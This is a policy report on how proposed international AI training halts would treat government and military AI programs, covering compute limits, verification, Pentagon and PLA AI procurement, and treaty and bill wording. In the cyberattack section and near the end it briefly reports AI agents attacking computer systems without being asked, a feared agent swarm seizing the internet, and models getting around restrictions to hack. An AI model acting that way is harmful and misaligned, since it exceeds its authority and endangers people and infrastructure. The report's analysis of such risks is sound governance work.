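# State and military AI programs in international training halts: exempt, covered or partly exempt

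## What a training halt is, and the three ways it could treat governments

An international training halt is an agreement among states to stop training AI models above a set scale or capability, for a fixed or open period. No such agreement is in force. Milder ideas already have wide support inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm it, not halting model training.

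Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Companies train most of them, so a halt would affect companies first. But governments also own AI chips and run AI models, and some could train their own. A halt agreement could exempt government and military programs, apply the same limits to them as to companies, or apply those limits but permit certain uses.

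### Training, inference and the units of scale

Training is any computation that changes a model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine how it behaves. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from very large datasets. Post-training is further training of an existing model, for instance to specialize it in one subject. Inference is running the finished model, such as to answer a user's question, and it leaves the parameters unchanged. An intelligence office that pastes a secret document into a purchased model is doing inference, but if it trains the model on a million secret documents, it is doing post-training, which a halt might forbid.

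A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. H100-equivalents measure how fast a set of chips can do that work. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Inspectors can also use this unit to add up chips of different makes.

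A calculation by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, connects the two. Their work is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The draft lets owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, an amount of hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and a real training run might use half of that speed. Each chip then delivers about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and 16 chips deliver about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. At that rate:

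- 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about two years.

A small laboratory could thus reach the lower figure in a week, but it probably wouldn't wait two years to reach the higher one. A cluster with a thousand times as many chips could reach the higher figure in less than a day, which is why large clusters cause the most worry. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the number of models that had passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2025 at about 30, the earliest being GPT-4.

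### What starts a halt, and what it forbids

The simplest halt begins on the date its treaty enters into force. Most proposals combine this with a compute limit, a number of FLOP that no training run may exceed without permission. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the mechanism for enforcing such a limit as a "Compute Pause Button". Limiting compute appeals to treaty drafters because chips are physical objects from a small number of suppliers, and because more training compute has tended to produce more capable models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a factor of ten thousand.

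A fixed compute limit also becomes less restrictive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the limit would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that a compute cap alone would not stop progress. To address this, the MIRI draft also restricts some research into better training methods.

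A capability trigger, by contrast, brings the halt into force when testing finds a dangerous ability in a model. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with this kind of trigger. The treaty uses a compute threshold to determine which models need scrutiny, and government AI safety institutes test those models during development. If the institutes judge the risk unacceptable, member states must make sure that development pauses.

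Such a trigger targets the danger itself, but it depends on tests that are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in a test's wording can change the result considerably, and they report the UK institute's own view that testing cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably cannot help anyone build a bioweapon, but that passing does not show that it can. Scher and colleagues would prefer a capability limit in principle, but they settle for a compute limit because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training.

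Some researchers have looked for a measure between compute and capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures and pointed to drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ considerably in capability.

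A halt stops developers from training new models but largely lets people keep using existing ones. The MIRI draft prohibits new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on models that predate the agreement. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval. Smaller runs need none, and existing models keep running. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers a blunter version for American companies, in which the government temporarily requires them to use all their computing capacity to serve outside customers, leaving none for training.

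### Who checks, and how a halt ends

Verifying a halt requires finding the chips and establishing what they are being used for. The MIRI draft creates an international technical body to do this, and requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for each run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. States would also use their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, known as national technical means. Scholefield and colleagues would have a network of national safety institutes test models. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. Nearly all of these measures depend on outsiders being able to enter the building, and a defense ministry has far more power than a company to keep them out.

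Proposals for ending a halt range from a fixed term to a test of safety. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would draw up the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or let it lapse. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data center so far, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started building one. MIRI prefers to continue the halt until researchers have a record of solving safety problems, and asks for twelve months' notice of withdrawal.

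The exit terms affect behavior even before anyone leaves the halt. Finke points out that developers who expect a halt to lapse could spend its last months preparing to race ahead, and a government could do the same.

### Three designs and one data center

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises questions about what a halt agreement should prohibit or permit, how its members should monitor compliance, and how they should respond to violations. The agreement must also specify whose activities it covers. This matters most for state programs, meaning AI development or use by a government body (including armed forces, intelligence agencies and national laboratories) or by a contractor acting for one.

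Suppose the halt uses the limits in the MIRI draft, and a defense ministry owns a data center with 20,000 H100-equivalents on a closed military base. The ministry runs a purchased language model there to summarize intelligence reports. It wants to post-train that model on classified files, using 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and to train a narrow model, one built for a single kind of task, to read radar images, using 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. It also plans to train its own frontier model, using 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

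A commercial-only halt binds companies and leaves state programs free. The ministry can do all four things, and in the simplest version it does not have to declare its chips or admit an inspector. The company that sold it the language model cannot train a successor for ordinary customers, but it could train one as the ministry's contractor, inside the ministry's data center, because that work belongs to a state program. Whether it could later sell the result to anyone else would depend on the wording of the treaty.

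An all-inclusive halt applies the same limits to companies and state programs. The ministry must register its chips and accept inspection. It may keep using AI to summarize reports because the halt does not restrict inference. It may train the radar model if it first shows inspectors the code and data and gets their approval. The post-training run is twice the permitted size, so the ministry must halve it or drop it. The ministry may not train the frontier model, even for military purposes.

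A halt with permitted state uses covers state programs but allows them a list of activities. The ministry's chips count toward the totals, and its frontier model stays forbidden. One version might let armed forces run existing models for any lawful purpose, post-train them for defensive work up to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and train narrow models without showing foreign inspectors the data. The ministry could then carry out everything except the frontier run. Inspectors would visit under managed access, a set of rules that lets a state hide unrelated secrets while showing that it complies. Depending on how long the list is, this design could range from nearly an all-inclusive halt to nearly a commercial-only one.

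### Why governments are the hard case

Armed forces want the abilities that are most likely to trigger a halt. Scholefield and colleagues reproduce a widely used list of dangerous capabilities that includes cyber-offense, weapons acquisition, deception, long-term planning and AI development.

Cyberattack is the clearest case. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* comments that AI agents can already find and exploit flaws in real software. Amodei's essay describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. That danger is a reason to slow down, but a cyber command might want such a swarm under its own control, or want to study one to defend against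 it. Generals may therefore see the same test results that persuade diplomats to stop training as a reason their country must continue.

Rivalry makes the problem worse because states do not want to fall behind, as MIRI acknowledges, and a government cannot easily see what another is training on a closed base. Yet military AI is also one of the dangers that might lead states to negotiate. Finke lists it, along with a failure of mutual deterrence, among the risks that signatories may want a halt to reduce.

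### Verification, credibility and participation

Three tests show how the designs differ. The first is verification, which is whether other parties can establish, from evidence they trust, that a state is keeping to the limits. In discussing how a halt should end, Finke separates two parts of this problem that also apply to the halt's limits. A rule must be clear enough that everyone knows what would count as meeting it, and the evidence must convince governments that distrust one another. A ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP meets the first requirement, but it fails the second if governments cannot find out what the chips on a rival's base are doing.

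A halt is credible if, even with its exceptions, it still prevents the training it was meant to prevent, so that its members have reason to keep obeying it. If an exception were wide enough, a state could build the kind of model the treaty was supposed to stop without breaking the treaty.

Participation concerns whether the states that could defeat the halt by staying outside, above all the United States and China, would join and remain. Finke warns that an agreement that takes too much control away from its members makes violations more likely. Inspection can therefore help with verification while making states less willing to sign. But Finke expects states that believe more strongly in the danger to care less about sovereignty, and points to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members accepted international nuclear inspections that they might otherwise have thought too expensive or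 too intrusive.

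## How governments and armed forces obtain advanced AI today

Armed forces get their most capable AI mainly from companies. In the United States, firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train frontier models for the general market, and the Defense Department pays to use them. Governments own some very large computers, and a few public institutions have trained sizeable language models, but there is no public evidence of a government training a frontier model of its own.

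### How models reach American military users

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for "frontier AI projects", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office called this a "commercial-first approach".

On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, launched seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for managing battles and another to give leading models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. Hegseth wanted each new model in service within 30 days of its public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers.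 He also told officials to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully behave as intended.

Hegseth promised substantial spending on computing, but he also meant to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into AI. The public text contains no plan for the department to train a frontier model itself, although classified annexes contain further initiatives.

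Most staff use these models through GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for sensitive but unclassified work. It had 1.3 million users after five months and almost 1.7 million by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The Pentagon later added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Fortune (2026) reported that the ChatGPT version keeps military data inside its own environment and that OpenAI does not train on that data. Much of the work is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

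Classified networks need a longer chain of suppliers. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only model from the original GenAI.mil partners in classified use. It got there through a 2024 deal in which, according to Fortune, Amazon Web Services provided the cloud and Palantir, a data analysis company, provided the secure software. Claude ran on Amazon's servers, and analysts used it through Palantir's program. A halt that exempted "military" chips would have to specify whether the exemption covered servers like these, which a company operates and an army uses.

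In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its secret and top secret networks. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop could not establish how many already had full authorization.

Military users often have worse tools than civilians. One official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents. The large models also need a cloud connection, which is one reason Defense One (2026) considers them unreliable for troops in the field and unusable for future autonomous weapons. Such weapons need smaller models that run on the device, and many of these models would fall below a halt's compute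 limit.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's memorandum also required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" of a model. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on February 26.

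President Trump responded the next day by ordering the whole government to stop using the company's products, as Michigan Public reported in *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, by September 2.

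Removing Claude took longer than that. American forces were using it in operations in Iran, and in mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that even starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Scientific American reported that technicians had to remove each connection separately, and that any replacement needed security approval before it could be used on a classified system. On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. A month later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations, according to Stan (2026), *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. Palantir runs some of the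 affected software, so Sankar had an interest in describing the change as smooth.

The legal dispute continues because the government labeled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the courts disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic for its refusal. According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), she blocked the risk label, the order to other agencies to cut ties, and the ban on military contractors doing unrelated business with the company.

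The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., then voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from performing authorized national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic petitioned against the ruling on October 13. Morse predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

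Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, and asked what would have happened if that model had fallen behind the frontier. His remedy was to sign up more companies and to use open models, whose parameters anyone can download. That protects the military against one supplier's refusal, but a training halt would stop all the suppliers at once. The dispute also gave the Pentagon a reason to want models that no company can restrict or withdraw.

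### Training company models on secret data

The Pentagon is discussing a plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, inside a data center cleared for secret work, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The Decoder adds that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data and would first test the models on unclassified material. Company staff could see the data only with a security clearance.

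Until now, models on these networks could process secret documents but could not be trained on them. The plan would move the military from inference to post-training. The Pentagon has not published the size of the training runs, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would fit within the MIRI draft's limits.

### How China's armed forces buy AI

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) also buys AI from outside suppliers. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) examined 343 published contracts for AI equipment from 2020. They identified 273 suppliers, most of them private technology companies, and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

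A later study from the same center, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou found that state-owned defense groups and their research institutes remained leading suppliers, but that nearly three quarters of the organizations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. Universities also won contracts.

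These figures show who sells to the PLA, but they reveal less about how much the PLA depends on frontier models. Both studies count many kinds of AI, including image recognition and drone software, and neither can count secret purchases. Reported ownership also does not reliably show whether a Chinese firm is independent of the state, which can influence private firms in ways that would complicate a treaty limited to companies.

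The PLA can also use a model without buying it. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT from Llama, an open model by the American company Meta. They took a 13-billion-parameter version and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's license prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it because the researchers had their own copy.

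The computation was probably tiny. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. If each record contained 1,000 tokens, the whole set would contain 10<sup>8</sup>, and the training would take:

6 × (1.3 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10<sup>8</sup> ≈ 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of the compute used in the smallest run needing approval under the MIRI draft. The 16 H100s that the draft lets anyone keep without monitoring could do that much computation in about eight minutes. A halt would do little to prevent this kind of military adaptation, whichever design it used.

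China's armed forces may find large-scale computing harder to obtain than models. The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a dispute over whether the controls work or merely push Chinese buyers to the black market and Chinese chipmakers to develop faster. State-owned companies such as China Telecom, a major phone and internet carrier, have large data centers, but published contracts do not show how much of this capacity the PLA can use.

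### Computers that governments own

The US Energy Department owns some of the most powerful computers in the world. Its national laboratories use them for science and for maintaining nuclear weapons without test explosions. The laboratories also work with AI companies. According to Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025), OpenAI has built specialized tools for their work on nuclear weapons safety, designed to run without connecting to anything outside a secure perimeter.

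El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, gives an idea of what a government could do with a machine it already has. It contains about 44,000 AMD accelerator chips, each of which performs roughly as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. At the speed assumed earlier for each H100-equivalent, El Capitan could complete:

- 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit on new training runs, in about six hours.
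- 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the size of the imaginary ministry's frontier run, in about 26 days.

These figures are optimistic. The laboratory bought El Capitan mainly for physics simulations, and in a long training run the machine would probably use its chips less efficiently than a cluster designed for AI would. The laboratory would also have to set aside its weapons calculations for a month or more.

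Newer machines would make this easier. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a computer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it planned to build with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. A Blackwell chip is at least twice as fast as an H100, so by the same arithmetic Solstice could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under a week. Hegseth's memorandum commits the military to using the computing platform of the Genesis Mission, a Trump administration program that connects the Energy Department's computers and data for AI research. There is therefore already little separation between civilian science machines and military computing.

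### Have governments trained large models themselves?

Several public institutions have trained language models above the MIRI draft's limit. The estimates below use the same rule of thumb as the ChatBIT calculation.

| Model | Trained by | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
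| TeleChat2-115B (2024) | China Telecom, a state-owned company | 115 billion | 10 trillion | 6.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Two Swiss federal universities and the Swiss national supercomputing center | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

All three are open models for general use, and none was a military project. The Abu Dhabi institute rented its computers from Amazon, while the Swiss team used Alps, a publicly owned supercomputer. Each training run used at least three times the compute the MIRI draft would permit, but none reached 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Public institutions can therefore train large models, though these were well behind the leading companies' models.

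A secret program would be harder to detect. MIRI judged in 2025 that large secret state data centers probably did not exist. Evidence from the US armed forces since then fits that judgment. The Pentagon kept using Claude during a war after declaring it a security risk, and spent about seven months replacing it with other companies' products. It would have had little reason to do either if it had its own frontier model. This is weaker evidence about intelligence agencies, which could keep a model from most of the military, and almost no evidence about China. MIRI's judgment remains plausible, but nobody outside these governments can confirm it.

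### What a commercial-only halt would freeze

If companies stopped training frontier models, the American military would soon stop receiving better ones. Hegseth's 30-day rule would still apply but would have no new releases to cover, so the armed forces could only adapt the models they already had. China's armed forces would face a similar freeze to the extent that they rely on Chinese companies and on open models from abroad. A halt that exempts state programs would therefore still restrain them at first, because few states have a program that could replace what companies supply.

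That restraint would last only until a government decided to train its own models. The United States already has suitable computers, and it could requisition or rent many more from companies that the halt left with spare capacity. Engineers would be harder to get, since most people who know how to train a frontier model work for the companies. The fastest way would be to hire those companies as contractors, and eight of them, including OpenAI and Google, already have agreements to work on the Pentagon's classified networks.

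## What published halt proposals say about government and military programs

Under a commercial-only halt, a government could still hire AI companies to train models for it. Whether a proposal allows this depends on its wording about who must obey the ban and what the ban forbids. Among the proposals discussed here, from 2023 to 2026, only one draft treaty explicitly mentions military development. Later draft treaties cover it through general wording. Most of the other proposals either address companies or call for a ban without saying who must obey it.

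### What an omission means in law

When a proposal does not mention armed forces, the legal effect depends on what kind of document it is.

If states agree by treaty not to train AI models above a certain size, their armed forces and military contractors may not do so either. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility from the International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law, the conduct of any state organ, such as an army, counts as the conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function. So does the conduct of private parties who act on the state's instructions, which would include an AI company training a model to a defense ministry's order. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) also bars a state from using its domestic law to excuse a breach.

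States that want to keep their armed forces out of a treaty write an exemption into it. The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation does not apply to military aircraft, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defense. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water does not mention armies, but it plainly applied to the military programs conducting the tests, because each party undertakes "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" such explosions.

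A state that promises "not to carry out" an activity must restrain itself, while a promise to "prohibit" and "prevent" it requires the state to restrain others. A halt treaty with only the second duty would be weaker, because a government could argue that it had promised only to police its companies. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in a 2007 case between Bosnia and Serbia. It held that a duty to prevent genocide implies a duty not to commit it, since it would be paradoxical if states had to stop others from doing what their own organs were free to do. A court might reason the same way about a halt, but genocide, unlike training a large model, is a crime under international law everywhere. Writing both duties into the treaty would be safer.

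National laws, by contrast, often don't cover the government by default. American courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied this presumption and held that the Postal Service could not use a procedure that lets a "person" challenge a patent. Context can overcome the presumption. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Court held that a wiretapping law beginning with the words "no person" applied to federal agents too.

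American states have even less power over the Pentagon. Kentucky tried to require federal installations, including Army bases, to get state air pollution permits. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that Kentucky could not do this because Congress had not clearly allowed states to impose such a requirement.

A company's pledge can bind only that company. A political declaration by governments creates no legal duty, so its wording on armed forces is only a sign of what those governments intend.

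### The draft that names military development

In 2023 Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, and a co-author drafted a treaty for a global compute cap. Each state would prohibit the "civilian or military" development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A separate clause forbids human-level AI and superintelligence for civilian or military purposes, and the draft has no exception for defense.

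Because the ban extends to possession and use, it would apply to existing models. By 2025 about 30 models had passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten times the cap. Armed forces would have to give up nearly every leading model they now use. The imaginary ministry could not keep summarizing intelligence reports with its purchased model if that model had taken more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Members would review the cap every year and might raise it to spare such models. As written, though, the draft would restrict a defense ministry much more than a halt to training would.

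States would also have to regulate systems between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Anyone developing or using one would have to show they were following safeguards, such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. The ministry's radar model, at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, falls in this range. But each state would write and enforce these rules itself, so the ministry would answer to its own government.

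The provisions on checking compliance are less definite. States would report the locations of their large concentrations of advanced hardware, but would commit only to negotiating in good faith over access for independent investigators. Another article would require "civilian" developers to share evidence of dangerous AI development and suspected breaches. Military developers would have no matching duty, although the state itself would have to report. Because the phrase "civilian or military" appears elsewhere in the draft, a government lawyer could argue that the omission of military developers here is deliberate.

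Miotti later co-wrote ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to prevent superintelligence for twenty years through national laws and an international treaty. The treaty would bind governments directly, but how the national laws affected armed forces would depend on each country's wording.

### General wording in MIRI's drafts

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues uses the same two-part structure as the 1963 test ban. Under Article I, each party "does not engage in or permit" activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, and must prohibit and prevent such development within its borders and jurisdiction. The limits on large training runs work the same way, so a state may neither conduct such a run nor allow anyone else to.

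Under the draft's definitions, any unauthorized development that breaks the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. This would include a defense ministry's training run even if the ministry argued that its purpose was defensive and had nothing to do with superintelligence. The draft also covers any group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, and its examples include "every supercomputer". It would therefore apply to a physics machine like El Capitan, even if a ministry argued that the machine was not an AI cluster.

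The drafters considered governments, even though the wording is general. Scher and colleagues write that a halt must involve all relevant companies and governments, and they list secret state-backed projects inside member countries among the ways it might fail.

How far a halt restricts military programs also depends on which activities it prohibits. Scher and colleagues cite the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as a precedent because it banned a weapon before armies had adopted it. The protocol prohibits states from using or transferring these lasers, but they point out that it does not prohibit testing them. If a halt copied that wording, an army could train a forbidden model as long as it never used or transferred it.

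The exceptions in the MIRI draft depend on the size and type of model. Scher and colleagues leave small training runs unrestricted and want explicit carve-outs for safe, application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars. A ministry could plausibly claim such a carve-out for a model that reads radar images, but less easily for one that selects targets. Other provisions cover chip registers, sensitive sites and permitted activities.

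*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains another version of the text. Its Article I is almost identical, but it uses "shall not" instead of "does not" to bar each party from engaging in or permitting the forbidden activities. Treaty lawyers normally use "shall" for binding duties, so "does not" is slightly weaker. The difference probably means little, since both versions provide for inspections and dispute resolution, and the book version acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

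A more important difference is who could later relax the rules for armies. In the book version, a council of 15 states makes most decisions by majority vote. The United States and China have permanent seats, but the other members could outvote them. In the November draft, the council starts with only those two countries and acts by consensus. Each can also veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. Neither could therefore exempt its own army without the other's consent, but the two could agree to relax the limits for both armies without a vote by the other members.

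### Bans without a named subject

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a short statement that tens of thousands of people signed. According to Scher and colleagues, it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

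The statement does not specify who would enact this prohibition or who would have to obey it. Since it contains no exceptions, the natural reading is that nobody may build superintelligence, including armies. The condition about public support supports this reading, because the public cannot consent to a program it does not know about. But the statement is a petition with no legal force, and it concerns only superintelligence. A government could sign a treaty with the same wording and still train a frontier model for its armed forces, as long as the model fell short of the treaty's definition of superintelligence.

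The campaign group PauseAI (2024) is more specific. It wants all UN member states to sign a treaty and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The treaty would forbid training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety could be guaranteed. A model would count as more powerful if it met any one of three conditions:

- It has more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters.
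- Its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.
- Its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

PauseAI's proposal never mentions military programs, but it would take the form of a treaty, so it would also bind the armed forces of the states that signed it. An international agency would have to approve new training runs for models above a certain size, and PauseAI suggests a threshold of one billion parameters. ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot, has 13 billion, so its developers would have needed the agency's approval under this proposal but not under the MIRI draft.

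The agency would also have to approve deployment, and it could approve only models without dangerous capabilities. But a cyber command may want a model because it can break into computers. Read literally, the proposal would therefore stop armed forces from deploying some of the models they would value most, even those small enough to train legally.

PauseAI's proposal is more permissive than MIRI's on large training runs. Its compute limit would not have ruled out Falcon 180B, TeleChat2-115B or Apertus 70B, the three public models that exceeded the MIRI draft's limit, although their developers would have needed approval. The proposal also exempts narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, and would probably exempt the ministry's radar model too.

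PauseAI urges countries to act alone rather than wait for a treaty. It singles out the United States and "California, specifically", because most leading AI companies are there. A California pause could bind those companies, but under the reasoning in *Hancock v. Train* it could not stop the Pentagon or the Energy Department from training a model unless Congress agreed.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

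The most detailed proposal before the US Congress is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), firms would then have to submit plans to the department before developing a model, and get its approval before releasing it to the public.

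The ban covers superintelligence and also systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to Reason's critical commentary *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), no person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six listed traits. The ban applies to the developer's internal use as well as public release.

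Whether the bill would bind the Pentagon depends on the meaning of "person". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, uses the wider phrase "person or entity" but does not explain whether an entity could be a federal agency. Under the presumption in *Return Mail*, a court would probably exclude agencies unless the bill's definitions or context showed that Congress meant to include them.

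The penalties suggest that the sponsors had companies in mind. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and entities would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution and which no court could impose on the Army. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which also presents it as a response to "Big Tech oligarchs" and a way to hold frontier labs to their own promises.

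The ban's purpose could also support the wider reading, in which it covers federal agencies. Sanders wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control", and being built by a government would not make a system easier to control. A court that followed *Nardone* might conclude that exempting federal agencies would defeat the law's purpose.

Congress could specify in one sentence whether a halt covers government programs, as it did for nuclear weapons. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms in their proposal with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing such weapons. The main law on the subject, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, bound most of the government but openly exempted the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's nuclear weapons at the time. The Act defines a "person" to include any "Government agency other than the Commission", and a separate section authorized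 the Commission to make the weapons.

The Pentagon's suppliers count as "persons" under the bill even if the Pentagon itself does not. The sponsors say that today's models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is one of the traits the bill forbids. If they are right, OpenAI and Google could not lawfully possess some of the models they now provide to the armed forces. The companies might argue that they were acting on the government's authority, but training a frontier model for the Pentagon would be legally risky for them. If the government is not a "person", a national laboratory using its own staff and supercomputer might still be free to train one.

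The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. If the United States joined one with an unqualified ban, it would have a duty to other states to keep its military from building superintelligence, even if the domestic law did not cover the Pentagon.

### Company commitments and broad principles

Some AI companies have already promised to stop development under certain conditions. Sanders's announcement quotes 2025 commitments by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. The quoted words contain no exception for military customers, so they arguably apply to a model trained for the Pentagon. These promises don't limit the Pentagon's own work, and the companies can rewrite them.

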